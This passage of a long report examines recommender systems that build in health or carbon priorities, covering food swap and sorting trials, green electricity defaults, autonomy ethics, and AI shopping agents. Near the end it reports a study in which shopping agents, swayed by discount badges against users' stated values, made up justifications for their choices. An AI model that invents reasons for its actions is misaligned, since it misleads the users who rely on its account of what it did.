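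Because the labels and swap offers always appeared together, the trial cannot separate their effects. A rough calculation suggests that the labels caused much of the reduction. Shoppers picked about 11 products per visit, and those in the climate group accepted about 0.6 swaps. For 0.6 swaps to lower the average footprint of 11 products by 3.3 kg per kilogram, each swap would have to cut a product's footprint by about 60 kg per kilogram, roughly seven times the average footprint on the first visit. Replacing beef might save that much, but few other swaps could. More likely, many shoppers saw the grades and avoided the products that would have triggered an offer.

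Jansen, van Kleef and Van Loo (2021), in *The use of food swaps to encourage healthier online food choices*, tested labels and swaps separately. They asked 550 Dutch adults to choose one of six products in each of four categories (breakfast cereals, crackers, pizzas and muesli bars), then added up the nutrition scores of the four choices. Lower scores are healthier, and the control group averaged 18.0. Swap offers lowered the total by 9.6 points, and Nutri-Score labels, which grade food from A to E, lowered it by 3.3. There was no sign that either weakened the other's effect. A banner announcing that Dutch consumers more often choose healthy products had no significant effect.

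In that experiment, the swap was always the healthiest of the six products, and the pictures had no prices or brand names. Such a swap is easier to accept than one in a shop with thousands of products, where the alternative may cost more or come from an unfamiliar brand. Still, the result shows that a swap can change choices without a label beside it.

Participants in the trial by Grummon and colleagues had more reason to choose realistically because the researchers told them that 25 people would receive the groceries from one of their visits, plus whatever was left of the budget. Afterwards, the researchers explained that the winners would get $50 instead. Almost all participants (94 percent) said they would pick similar products in real life, but none of them received the food they chose in the trial.

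### A trial in which swaps barely changed the basket

In *Offering within-category food swaps to reduce energy density of food purchases*, Forwood, Ahern and colleagues (2015) tested whether offering swaps led shoppers to buy food with fewer calories per gram, and found no significant effect. They randomly assigned 1,610 British adults to a simulated supermarket with or without swaps, where participants bought 12 items from a list, such as a loaf of bread, a dairy dessert and "a treat for you to eat now".

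Each offer contained up to two foods from the same shelf as the original, within 10 percent of its weight and price and with at least 100 kilojoules less energy per 100 grams. For instance, one offer replaced a seeded loaf with a granary loaf. Participants received about four offers each, and 47 percent of those in the swap groups accepted none.

Baskets of shoppers offered swaps averaged 24 kilojoules per 100 grams less than the control group's, a difference of about 2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval ranged from 52 kilojoules lower to 4 higher, so the data are compatible with a small benefit or none. Even if everyone had accepted every swap, the reduction would have been only 83 kilojoules, or 8 percent.

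The trial also lost more than half its participants. Of the 1,610, 622 did not finish, a technical error ruled out 110, and 158 did not follow the shopping list closely enough. That left 720, fewer than the 954 the researchers had calculated they needed to detect a small effect. The losses were similar across the groups, which makes a biased comparison less likely.

Forwood and colleagues also asked whether people accept more swaps if they have consented to them. They called some swaps "consented" and others "imposed", but the two differed only in the wording of an introductory message. The message for consented swaps read "Please shop using the website and give us feedback", and the one for imposed swaps read "Your task is to shop using the website and give us feedback". Both groups had just read that the site would suggest foods with fewer calories. The researchers did not ask in either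 message whether shoppers wanted suggestions, and both groups got them.

Acceptance rates were nearly the same, although people who got the politer message rated the shopping experience slightly higher. This is little evidence about real consent. A proper test would randomly assign some shoppers to a site that asks before suggesting anything and makes no suggestions if they decline, and others to a site that makes suggestions without asking.

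### Changing the order of the list

In *Prominent positioning and food swaps are effective interventions*, Koutoukidis, Jebb and colleagues (2019) compared offering food swaps with sorting products by saturated fat, which is closer to re-ranking. They asked 1,240 British adults to buy ten everyday foods that are major sources of saturated fat, such as butter, cheese and desserts, in the same simulated supermarket that Forwood and colleagues used. One group saw each category sorted from least to most saturated fat. A second saw products in random order and was offered swaps, a third had both the sorting and the swaps, and a fourth saw products in random order without swaps.

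Among the 1,088 people who completed the task, saturated fat supplied 25.7 percent of the energy in the control group's baskets. Sorting lowered this by 5.0 percentage points, and swaps lowered it by 2.0. The two together lowered it by 5.4, not significantly more than sorting alone. Once shoppers had chosen from the sorted list, there was less for a swap to improve. People in the combined group typically received four swap offers instead of seven, and most of them accepted none. Neither sorting nor swaps made the baskets significantly more expensive for their weight.

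Participants saw nothing in the shop that explained how the lists were sorted. One sentence in the consent form said the study was about reducing saturated fat, but only the swap groups were reminded of this later. The sorted lists therefore worked without a label or an explanation, although people could open a product's page to see its nutrition facts.

Sorting by one nutrient can affect others. Sugar rose from 15.4 to 17.7 percent of the energy in the baskets, which the researchers attribute to desserts, where products with less saturated fat tended to contain more sugar. But the baskets also contained about 2,000 fewer kilocalories in total. Multiplying the averages suggests that the amount of sugar hardly changed, and that its share rose mainly because everything else supplied less energy.

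The effect might be smaller in a real shop. Participants did not pay for the food or eat it, and someone who wants to finish a paid task has a reason to take the first acceptable product. But they looked at an average of 29 pages of products to choose about 12 items, so they did not just click on whatever came first.

The comparison with random order matters more for recommender systems. Sorting purely by saturated fat amounts to setting the value weight λ to 1 within each category, and the control group's list ignored relevance too. A real shop would start from an order that reflects popularity, promotions or the shopper's history. Giving health a modest weight would move fewer products than sorting by health alone, which might make a regular customer scroll past the low-fat spreads to find the usual brand. The trial does not show how either list would compare with a personalised one.

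Position also seems to matter most among products a person already intends to buy. Koutoukidis and colleagues mention a trial in an online school canteen, where repositioning fruit and vegetable snacks did not increase orders. They told their own shoppers to buy butter or margarine, and the sorted list affected only which one they chose. Putting apples above chocolate might work less well for someone looking for chocolate.

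### Preselecting green electricity

Electricity suppliers can favour low-carbon power without ranking options, by making the greener tariff the default. Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2021), in *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults*, studied two Swiss suppliers that did this, one in 2009 and the other in 2016. Together the suppliers had more than 200,000 household and 8,000 business customers, who received slightly more expensive renewable power unless they asked for the conventional tariff or a premium renewable one.

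The University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change* reports that the share of households on the conventional tariff fell from 97 to 15 percent at one supplier and from 98.8 to 11 percent at the other. The share of small and medium-sized businesses on that tariff fell slightly less, from 97 to 23 percent and from 99.3 to 15.3 percent. In the sixth year after the first supplier's change, 80 percent of its households and 71 percent of its smaller businesses still had the green tariff. The researchers found no evidence that customers used more electricity because it was green.

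The suppliers did not randomly choose who got the new default, so this is mainly a comparison of the same customers before and after. More than four-fifths of households moved from one tariff to another when the default changed, and it is hard to think of another event that would have caused this. If the change were only a few percentage points, the lack of randomisation would be a serious weakness.

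The effect on emissions is much less certain than the effect on contracts. Gewinner (2019), in *Default Rules as a Soft Incentive in Promoting Renewable Energy Uptake*, reports that before the 2016 change that supplier's conventional tariff was 75 percent nuclear and 20 percent hydropower, while the new default was almost all hydropower. Both sources emit little carbon, so switching between them reduced emissions very little. As an illustration of the potential elsewhere, Liebe and colleagues calculated that a default with an 80 percent effect on German households would save about 45 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. That figure assumes that German households would respond as the Swiss did and that the extra demand would replace fossil fuels.

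### Why some effects are so much larger than others

Eighty percent of households on a tariff and a five-point fall in saturated fat can't be compared directly because they are in different units. Still, preselection clearly changed what most people received, while most shoppers turned down most swaps.

Part of the explanation is how much a person has to do. *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* lists three common reasons for accepting a default: it saves the effort of deciding, people take it as a recommendation, and choosing something else feels like losing it. With a green tariff, all three favour the supplier's priority. With a swap offer, the shopper has already picked something, so the effort of reconsidering and the feeling of loss both favour the original product. Timing matters too. Forwood and colleagues found that the odds of accepting a swap were 22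 percent higher when it appeared as the shopper chose the product than at the checkout.

A sorted list falls between the two. The shopper has to choose something anyway and hasn't yet picked an item that would need replacing. Koutoukidis and colleagues suggest that sorting acts on quick, automatic decisions, whereas a swap requires deliberate thought. They acknowledge that their trial can't separate this explanation from the effect of timing, because shoppers saw the sorted list before their first choice and the swap after it.

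Another difference is how good a substitute the favoured option is. Renewable power works exactly as well as nuclear power in the home, and at the supplier Gewinner studied, it cost a typical four-room household about four francs more a month. A food swap can change the taste and texture of a meal, and the replacement may not suit the recipe. In the trial by Forwood and colleagues, shoppers accepted 36 percent of swaps for pasta, rice and noodles but only 6 percent for fresh poultry.

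Swaps also vary in how much they can improve a basket, and the two trials differ much more in this than in how willing people were to swap. Adding up the results for each food category in the trial by Forwood and colleagues gives an acceptance rate of about 23 percent, close to the 25 to 27 percent that Grummon and colleagues recorded. The granary loaf that Forwood and colleagues give as an example has about a fifth fewer calories per gram than the seeded one, whereas a beef product can have several times the footprint of a chicken one. Grummon and colleagues also allowed the search for alternatives to widen from the same subcategory to the whole department, and they graded every product.

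Wider swaps have a drawback, however. Forwood and colleagues found that people were less likely to accept a swap the more calories it saved. They also cite an earlier trial in a real online supermarket, where swaps from anywhere in the shop, such as yogurt for cream, cut the saturated fat in purchases by about 10 percent. A retailer therefore has to find swaps that save enough to be worth offering but are close enough to the original for people to accept.

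Green defaults don't always work. *New Perspectives on Green Energy Defaults* (Mundaca and Moncreiff, 2021) reports a randomised experiment in the United Kingdom, based on the design of earlier laboratory studies, whose initial results indicated no effect. One possible reason is that people in an experiment have nothing to do but consider the choice, while a household can leave a letter from its electricity supplier unopened. *Beyond Standard Defaults* suggests another reason, that shoppers may see a green default as pressure to do the socially desirable thing and react against it, and reports that a different design, the "reason default", reduced this reaction.

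There is some evidence that such methods still work when people spend real money. Wyse, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Interventions Delivered Using Digital Food Environments*, reviewed 11 trials in working online ordering systems. Across the seven trials whose energy results they could combine, the interventions reduced the energy content of orders by an average of about a third of a standard deviation. But the review covers many techniques, including labels, prompts and changes in item order, so a shop cannot use this average to predict the effect of any one of them.

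Healthier grocery purchases may not lead to a healthier diet. *A Behaviorally Informed Mobile App to Improve the Nutritional Quality of Grocery Shopping* describes three randomised trials of phone apps that suggested lower-salt products. Participants bought less salt, but there was no evidence that they ate less of it. People also eat at work and in restaurants, and can add salt at the table.

### Does staying with a default mean preferring it?

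In the year before the supplier changed the default, 97 percent of households had a conventional electricity tariff. After the change, 80 percent kept the green one. If both figures reflected what households wanted, most of them would have changed their minds when the default changed, which is very unlikely. Keeping the default must therefore be weak evidence of preference in at least one of the two years, and probably in both.

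Some customers want the green tariff and are glad they don't have to arrange it. Others never noticed the change, meant to switch and forgot, assumed the supplier had picked the best tariff for them, or didn't care. A record of who stayed doesn't distinguish between these customers.

The letter announcing the 2016 change made the alternative easy to miss. According to Gewinner, the supplier put the price comparison in a postscript, which gave the monthly price for an average four-room household as about 95 francs for the green tariff and 91 for the conventional one. Most of the customers who logged in to the web portal selected the green tariff, which they would have received without doing anything. Gewinner takes this as a sign that they had misunderstood the procedure, though some may have wanted to confirm a choice they liked.

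The green default may also have suited most people better than the old one. Momsen and Stoerk (2014), in *From intention to action*, report that 50 to 90 percent of survey respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and other European countries favour renewable energy, even at a small premium, yet fewer than 3 percent buy it. If the survey answers are sincere, inertia was keeping people from the tariff they wanted, and the default removed that obstacle. Gewinner adds that most customers have weak or no preferences about electricity, and that regular bills repeatedly reminded those with strong preferences to switch. But survey respondents can say they would pay more for wind power without having to do so.

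Ghesla, Grieder and Schubert (2019), in *Nudging the Poor and the Rich*, tested the inference directly. In 2013, a Swiss utility introduced five contracts, ranging from cheap and less green to expensive and very green, and made one in the middle the default. Four years later, the researchers asked customers which contract they would choose if they had to decide now, with no option preselected. They compared 1,362 answers with the contracts these households held.

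Many households on the default contract would have preferred a different one. Some would have chosen something cheaper, while others would have paid more for a greener contract. The default therefore kept some of the customers who cared most about the environment from buying a greener contract. People were more likely to stay with the default if they were uninformed, found the choice complex, had put off deciding or took the default as a recommendation. These traits were more common in poorer and less educated households, so the default also raises a question of fairness.

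Defaults don't explain every mismatch between the contracts people hold and the ones they say they prefer. Among respondents who had opted out of the default and picked another contract, only 60 percent chose the same one in the survey. About three-quarters of the rest held a cheaper contract but said they preferred a greener one. Their preferences may have changed, or they may have wanted to give a respectable answer, even though the questionnaire warned them that people often choose differently when no money is at stake. An active choice in a survey is better evidence of what people want than a failure to opt out, but it is still imperfect.

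A default may also create the preference it later seems to reveal. *Enhanced "Green Nudging"* cites an experiment by Pichert and Katsikopoulos in which people asked for more money to give up default green electricity than they were willing to pay to get it. If having the green tariff makes people value it more, we can't infer from a survey of contented customers five years later what they would have chosen at the start. In other settings, defaults seem to leave no lasting preference. In an experiment reported in *From self-interest to collective action*, participants decided how much to take from a shared resource, and the effects of both selfish and generous defaults disappeared once people had to choose without one.

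The same caution applies to the food trials, but to different degrees. Accepting a swap takes a deliberate click after seeing both products, so it reveals more about a shopper's preference than keeping a preselected tariff does, although guilt can also prompt the click. Taking the first margarine on a sorted list shows that the shopper found it good enough, but not that they preferred it to an unseen butter on the third page.

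## When does favouring a value respect a user's autonomy?

A household can keep a green energy tariff for six years without ever having chosen it. Whether the supplier respected the household's autonomy depends on what autonomy involves, which philosophers dispute. Most accounts require, in some form, that people have options they can really take, are competent to judge those options, and act on motives that are their own.

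### What autonomy requires

Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, takes two conditions for autonomy from biomedical ethics. Liberty is independence from controlling influences, and agency is the capacity to act intentionally. Varshney argues that recommenders deprive users of liberty by steering them, and often of agency too, because users rarely give informed consent and many online services are take-it-or-leave-it.

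*AI-powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy* (del Valle and Lara, 2023) gives a procedural account of autonomy, in which autonomy depends on how people reach a choice rather than on what they choose. Its two components are competence and authenticity. On this view, a shopper who understands the difference between a beef and a vegetable lasagne, and picks the beef because she likes it, is as autonomous as one who picks the vegetable one.

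In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023) sort philosophers' accounts of autonomy into two families. Internalists, such as Frankfurt, hold that people act autonomously when they act on motives they recognise as their own, however odd those motives look to others. Externalists hold that autonomy requires responding to good reasons, which takes some grasp of the facts and the likely consequences. If others have manipulated a person so thoroughly that she endorses the motives they gave her, internalists usually have to accept that she is autonomous. Externalists can deny it, but then they have to explain which influences disqualify a motive and which are part of an ordinary upbringing.

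Both families focus on the individual's own mind. Relational accounts also include the opportunities that a person's surroundings offer, such as the options available to them. For example, a shopper with good judgement and settled tastes still can't choose a dish that the site has made impossible to find.

Bonicalzi and colleagues also distinguish being autonomous from having a right to be treated as autonomous. A misleading advertisement violates that right even for experienced users who see through it.

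Varshney claims that recommenders take away liberty, but this goes too far if it treats every influence as control, because a friend's restaurant tip would then take away liberty too. Bonicalzi and colleagues reply that no plausible account of autonomy requires freedom from all outside influence, because psychologists have found that even trivial features of a situation can affect people's choices. A recommender can also support autonomy by narrowing the options, since someone with ten minutes to plan a week's meals can judge five suggestions better than five thousand.

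Varshney proposes using the Index of Autonomous Functioning to measure how well a recommender respects autonomy. Psychologists use this scale to rate how far people act in line with their values, take an interest in their own experience and resist control by others. Researchers could assess a system by averaging the scores of many users. But the index measures a lasting personal trait, so a change in how one shop ranks products is unlikely to affect users' scores much. Answers to questions about a particular purchase would probably change more.

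### The case for a built-in priority

The best-known defence of steering people's choices is libertarian paternalism, which Thaler and Sunstein popularised in 2008. The usual example is a school cafeteria. Staff have to lay out the food somehow, so they may as well choose an order that leads pupils to eat more healthily, as long as the pupils can still take whatever they like. Applied to an online shop, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

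1. The shop has to show its products in some order, and any order affects what people choose.
2. All the products stay on sale, so shoppers can still buy what they want.
3. Many shoppers endorse the goal, such as eating better or cutting emissions.
4. The shop therefore respects its customers' autonomy when it picks an order that serves the goal.

*Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* reports that there is no entirely neutral way to present options, because a designer always has to arrange them somehow. The shop therefore can't be faulted just for choosing an order, but this doesn't show which order is justified. A shop that ranked products by profit margin could defend itself the same way.

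Every ranking influences users' choices, but some rankings respect their autonomy more than others. Sorting products by price respects a shopper's autonomy if she asked to see the cheapest first. Ranking them by her predicted taste respects it less, because the ranking is based on her past behaviour rather than on a request. It respects her autonomy less still if she wouldn't endorse that behaviour, as with the Twitter users who did not prefer the political tweets their clicks had produced. A ranking that favours low-carbon products can therefore be better than one based on clicks, but the provider has to show why.

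An option can be more or less open to a customer. A regular buyer of one brand of beef lasagne can type its name into the search box, wherever the site ranks it under "dinner ideas". But if the lasagne is on page ten, a new customer who is only browsing may never learn that the site sells it, so in practice the option is hardly open to them. A provider that relies on the premise that options stay open should check how hard its demoted products are to find, including for people who don't know what to search for.

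*Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* describes a design that avoids most of this problem. The system ranks recipes by the user's predicted taste and highlights the healthier ones. No recipe becomes harder to find, and users can see which ones the site is promoting. Highlighting may change fewer choices than reordering, though.

On whether users endorse the goal, Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 19,000 consumers in eight countries by the consultancy BCG. Up to 80 percent said they thought about sustainability in their daily purchases, but only 1 to 7 percent had changed what they bought. As with green electricity, some of these people may really want the greener option, and a carbon priority would help them find it. But a shop can't identify them from the survey.

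A user can sincerely endorse a goal without agreeing to how much weight the system gives it. A shopper who wants lower emissions might be glad to see the vegetable lasagne above the beef one at λ = 0.3, but annoyed to see baby porridge above both at λ = 0.9. A majority also can't consent for everyone else. In the US trial of food swaps, nearly a quarter of those who answered did not approve of shops offering climate swaps. To steer those customers too, the shop needs a reason that doesn't depend on their agreement, and whether it has one depends on who benefits from the priority.

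### Health and the user's own aims

A health priority is paternalistic, because the provider steers people for their own good. Libertarian paternalists defend this by arguing that people sometimes choose badly by their own standards. Someone who is trying to eat less salt but forgets to check the label is better off by her own standards if the site lists the low-salt soup first.

This defence doesn't extend to a customer who knows the soup is salty and wants it anyway. The shop would be replacing his aim with its own, and his lunch harms nobody else. His illness might cost taxpayers money, but that is an argument about harm to others rather than his own good, and the harm from one bowl of soup is tiny.

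A shop knows less about its customers than they know about themselves. It can't tell whether butter is for everyday use or a birthday cake, or whether a customer who orders high-calorie food is recovering from an illness. A health priority is easiest to defend when the user has stated the aim, as when someone tells a recipe site that she has high blood pressure. Otherwise the shop is guessing, so the priority should be mild and easy to avoid.

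### Climate and harm to others

The justification for a carbon priority doesn't depend on the shopper's aims in the same way, because people who don't care about emissions still cause them. It resembles John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to restrict a person's liberty to prevent harm to others but not merely for that person's own good. If the principle can justify a law, it can presumably justify something as mild as reordering a list. The provider can then ask an unwilling user to accept some burden, but only if the priority prevents real harm and the burden is proportionate to that harm.

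On a single Google Maps trip, the benefit to others may justify only a very short delay. Google's figures for 2024 imply a saving of about 0.45 kg of carbon dioxide per trip. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of harm, that saving is worth 9 cents, or about 22 seconds to a driver who values time at $15 an hour. A three-minute delay costs the same driver 75 cents, so the route would have to save nearly 4 kg for the benefit to others to cover it. Saving money on fuel gives the driver another reason to accept the delay, but that benefit goes to the driver rather than to others.

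Food swaps can justify a larger burden on the shopper. On the same assumption, a swap away from beef that saved 20 kg would be worth $4 of cost or inconvenience. But this holds only if the footprint estimates are roughly right. If a shop promotes a product because it has underestimated the footprint, the shopper bears the cost or inconvenience and nobody benefits.

It's less clear whether people accept advice that serves the group at an individual's expense. The nearest experiment is *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?* by Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020), which asked 1,589 US adults which of two kinds of advice an app should show. One kind was more likely to work for anyone who followed it, but more people would follow the other.

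In one scenario, a driver in an unfamiliar area needs to catch a flight. The app can show a longer but quicker route, which gives a 90 percent chance of catching the flight but which only 15 percent of users will follow, or a shorter but slower route, which gives a 15 percent chance but which 90 percent will follow. For some participants, the figures were 60 and 45 percent instead of 90 and 15. Others considered investing for retirement, training for a 5-kilometre run or living more healthily. Some participants answered as the app's developer, some answered as its user, and some said which advice was more ethical.

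The researchers excluded nearly half the participants, mostly for failing an attention check or misunderstanding the probabilities. Among the 817 who remained, 81 percent preferred the more effective advice. The share was 90 percent for the drive to the airport, 81 percent for investing and 74 percent for each of the other two scenarios. People's roles made no significant difference.

Dove and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that people avoid decisions that are worse for an individual, even if they increase the total benefit. But in this experiment the popular advice did not help more people succeed. If 15 percent of users follow advice that works 90 percent of the time, 13.5 in every 100 reach their goal by following it, the same number as when 90 percent follow advice that works 15 percent of the time. With the smaller gap, it is 27 either way. The popular advice helps the group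 more only if partial success counts, as it might with healthier living but not with catching a flight. This may be why the preference for effective advice was strongest among people who saw the airport scenario.

Both kinds of advice also served the user's own goal, so the experiment doesn't show whether drivers would accept a slower route for the sake of strangers. A direct test would vary the delay and the emissions saved, and record which routes drivers take.

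### The manipulation objection

Some built-in priorities work because people don't think about them. In the British trial that sorted products by saturated fat, the shop did not explain the order, and some of the Swiss suppliers' customers probably stayed on the green tariff because they never read the letter. Bonicalzi and colleagues use "manipulation" for tricking people into a belief or an action. They are most concerned about systems that override what users want by exploiting mental weaknesses or hiding their influence, and they urge caution even when the goal is health or sustainability. *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems* gives the example of airline websites that nudge travellers into buying extras they don't need. If it is wrong for an airline to exploit inertia to sell extras, a good cause does not obviously make it right for a grocer to exploit inertia to sell healthier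 food.

The best defence of a built-in value priority is that influencing people without their noticing is not the same as tricking them. Nobody can deliberate about five thousand products, so the shop has to narrow them down somehow. If it had ranked them by clicks, shoppers who took the first option would have ended up with the beef. Bonicalzi and colleagues add that relying on a trustworthy source can be good judgement, since people have limited time and attention. Accepting a sensible default is often reasonable for the same reason.

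This reply works only if the influence doesn't depend on a false belief. Suppose a site puts low-carbon dishes at the top under the heading "Picked for you". A shopper will assume that the order reflects her tastes and may try the first dish for that reason. She has been misled, even if she likes the dish. The same order under the heading "Lower-carbon dinners" would not mislead her. Bonicalzi and colleagues suggest also testing whether people would endorse the motive they acted on if they had enough time and mental energy to consider it. A shopper who chose the low-carbon dish because it looked good would probably endorse that motive, but one who chose it because a message made her feel ashamed might not.

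### Preferences the system helped to form

A recommender can also change what people want. Bonicalzi and colleagues describe how a system assigns users to categories and strengthens the fit by showing them more of what matches, until someone thinks of herself as a fan of a genre that never used to matter to her. Brown argues that recommenders affect people's capacity to be themselves. Suggestions can change what people produce, too. Varshney cites an experiment in which predictive text made people's writing shorter, more predictable and less colourful.

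The worry with a built-in priority is that the provider will later cite these changed preferences as support for it. Suppose a grocery site ranks the vegetable lasagne above the beef one because of its carbon footprint. More people click on it, partly because it is at the top. The site retrains its model on those clicks, and the vegetable lasagne's relevance score rises from 0.8 to 0.95 while the beef's falls from 1.0 to 0.9. The vegetable lasagne now ranks first even at λ = 0, and the provider can say it is only giving shoppers what they like.

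The best reply to the charge that the site has corrupted its users is that every taste is shaped by something. People learn to like food by trying it, and a shopper who discovers that she enjoys vegetable lasagne has not lost any autonomy. An internalist would say that the preference is hers if she endorses it, wherever it came from. The old ranking shaped preferences too, so a taste for beef that grew under a click-based list is no more authentic. This reply answers the charge well, but it doesn't make the clicks good evidence that users wanted the priority in the first place.

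A provider can get better evidence by looking for preferences that the priority did not produce. It could survey customers before the launch, or keep a random group on the old ranking, then show both groups the products in random order and compare their choices. If people who had the carbon priority still choose the vegetable lasagne more often, their tastes have probably changed. If the difference disappears, the clicks mostly reflected position. Neither result would show whether users welcomed the change, so the provider would also need to ask users who understood how it came about.

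### When an agent buys for the user

AI shopping agents change the argument because the user may not see a list. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) arranges what an agent can do in five steps: recommend a product, shortlist it, put it in the cart, go to the checkout and buy it. A user can still compare products if the agent provides a shortlist, but sees only the product that arrives if the agent goes straight to buying.

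The defence of built-in priorities can then no longer rely on options staying open. The beef lasagne may still be on sale, but the user doesn't know about it. The defence has to depend more on the user's endorsement, which must come earlier because the user can't scroll past a choice the agent has already made. The duty not to mislead also becomes stricter. People who delegate a purchase expect the agent to act for them, so an agent that spends their money on a cause they haven't agreed to is more like a disloyal employee than a shop that promotes a cause in its window.

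Whose interests a shopping agent serves depends partly on who supplies it. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* distinguishes "bowling-shoe" agents, which shoppers borrow from the shop as bowlers borrow shoes from the alley, from "bring-your-own" agents. Shoppers have more reason to question whether a borrowed agent serves their goals.

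Agents also have leanings that nobody chose. Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, gave 30 everyday tasks to six language models, 100 times each, and to 100 US adults. The prompts did not mention any values. Three of the tasks involved paying more for something other than the product itself.

| Option that cost more | People who chose it | Models that chose it |
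|---|---|---|
| Fruit from a farmers' market, $50 instead of $45 | 76% | Claude always; the other five at most 5% of the time |
| Battery from a shop that doesn't sell customer data, $15 instead of $12.50 | 70% | All six always |
| Flight with the lowest emissions | 28% | Claude and Llama 3 about 50% of the time; the others 0 to 17% |

The choices were hypothetical, and people may be more generous when they aren't paying. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and reordering the options changed their answers substantially, so the exact percentages matter little compared with the disagreement between models. Someone who asked for a flight without mentioning emissions would have received a greener and more expensive one about half the time from one assistant and never from another. Arunasalam and colleagues point out that matching the average person would not solve this. If 60 percent of people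 would choose the greener product, an assistant should not buy it for a random 60 percent of its users. It should find out what each user wants, which the models rarely did.

Language models that show concern for the environment may not make greener purchases. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) found that language models tend to show more concern for the environment than the average German survey respondent. But in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), by Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, agents given no instructions about values leaned towards frugality and conformity, choosing cheap and popular options. The study tested four agents on 14 tasks, such as buying milk or booking a flight, on copies of real websites. This finding is tentative because only 55 usable runs had no stated value or preference, about one for each combination of agent and task.

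When Gebreegziabher and colleagues told the agents what the user valued, the agents usually acted on those values. For example, an agent acting for someone who cared about the welfare of people and nature tended to pick organic products. But discount and bestseller badges often overrode the user's values, and some agents then made up a justification, such as calling organic milk innovative. GPT-4o averaged 2.6 steps on tasks with badges and 5.9 on tasks without them. The two sets of tasks differed in other ways, which may explain part of the gap, but a regression that controlled for task type also found fewer steps with badges.

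A product's position on the page affects whether AI agents choose it, as it does with people. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows, and had agents choose something suitable for a typical person. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and tags. Claude Sonnet 4 was an estimated 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference. All three were less likely to choose products marked "Sponsored" and more likely to choose those marked "Overall Pick". After an update, Gemini switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, so a user's agent can start buying different things even when the user's instructions haven't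 changed.

A shop's carbon ranking or a seller's advertising could therefore influence purchases through an agent even if the user never visits the site. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) offered language models two equivalent products, added a sentence of praise to one and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, the claim "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a 13 percent higher price for headphones, or about $17 on a $130 pair. "Recommended by audio experts" offset almost 20 percent. With Claude Sonnet, each claim offset less than 2 percent. Popularity can be a sign of quality, so paying more for a popular product isn't necessarily a mistake, but the buyer would not know that the agent had decided to do so.

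Agents can also protect users from a platform's priorities. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compared agents' choices of Amazon sellers with those of BuyBox, Amazon's algorithm for picking the default seller. BuyBox heavily favoured products that Amazon itself sold or shipped. The agents gave more weight to ratings and price, even without guidance, and readily changed their priorities when prompted to. Such an agent could increase the autonomy of a user who would otherwise have accepted the default seller.

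The two kinds of value priority remain different when an agent does the buying. An agent that buys low-fat cheese for someone who only asked for cheese replaces the user's judgment of what is good for them with its own. If it instead picks the lower-emission of two flights with the same price and similar times, it leaves the user no worse off and may spare other people some harm. If the greener flight costs more, the agent should book it only if the user has agreed in advance to pay the difference. Otherwise, it should give the user a shortlist to choose from.

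The method that Buecheler and colleagues used for advertising claims could help users give that agreement. A developer could take two products that differ only in price and carbon emissions, and raise the price of the lower-carbon one until the agent chose it only half the time. Users could then accept or refuse the resulting limit, such as paying up to 8 percent more for half the emissions.

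## What should users be told, and what does telling them change?

Users can accept or refuse a built-in priority only if they know about it. A site can disclose some parts of a priority but not others. Suppose the grocery site ranks dishes with a weight of λ = 0.3 on carbon, which puts the vegetable lasagne above the beef one. It could tell a shopper four separate things.

| What the site discloses | A sentence it could display |
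|---|---|
| That a value affects the ranking | "We move lower-carbon dishes up this list." |
| How much the value counts | "Carbon footprint makes up 30 percent of a dish's score, and your tastes make up 70 percent." |
| How the value moved this item | "This lasagne is first because of its low footprint. Going by your tastes alone, it would be second." |
| Where the data come from | "We estimated this footprint from the ingredients, because the maker has not published one." |

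A shopper who knows that a list favors lower-carbon dishes won't assume that it simply reflects her tastes, and can look for another way to sort it or another shop. But she can't tell from "We move lower-carbon dishes up this list" how strong the priority is, because the statement is true both at λ = 0.3 and at λ = 0.9, when baby porridge comes first.

Disclosing the weight a recommender gives to a built-in value helps auditors, who can inspect it, more than it helps users. Users would learn more from a limit in familiar units, such as "We never recommend a route that takes more than three minutes longer."

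The site can easily calculate the carbon weight's effect on a single item by sorting the list with and without the weight and comparing the item's two positions. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, designed a similar feature for a social media feed. They note that the "Why you see this" notes on platforms such as Facebook and TikTok name broad categories of data but not how strongly each one counted. In their mock-up of TikTok, each post has a coloured icon that shows which kind of data contributed most to the recommendation, and roughly how much. They left out the full breakdown to avoid overloading users. The 19 people they interviewed found the mock-up's features helpful for interpreting recommendations, but interviews about a mock-up can't show whether people would choose differently.

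The source of the data matters because a site can describe its ranking truthfully and still mislead people about emissions. If the site has underestimated a product's footprint, it can correctly say the product ranks first because of its low emissions score. The shopper will then think she is cutting her emissions when she may not be. She can allow for this only if she knows the figure is an estimate.

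### Plain facts and persuasive wording

A site could put most of these sentences in an explanation, the short text beside an item that gives a reason for recommending it. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, published in July 2026, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller tested whether explanations that mention sustainability change what people choose. Of their 529 participants, 262 chose an instant coffee and 267 chose a hotel in Vienna.

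Participants first selected the features they wanted, such as a dark roast for coffee or a pool for hotels, and ranked them by importance. A recommender then picked four items that matched the same top-ranked features. Two of the four also had a green attribute. For coffee, this was a packaging claim such as "recyclable", and for hotels it was an environmental certificate such as Green Key. The researchers hid brands, prices and ratings so they would not affect the choice.

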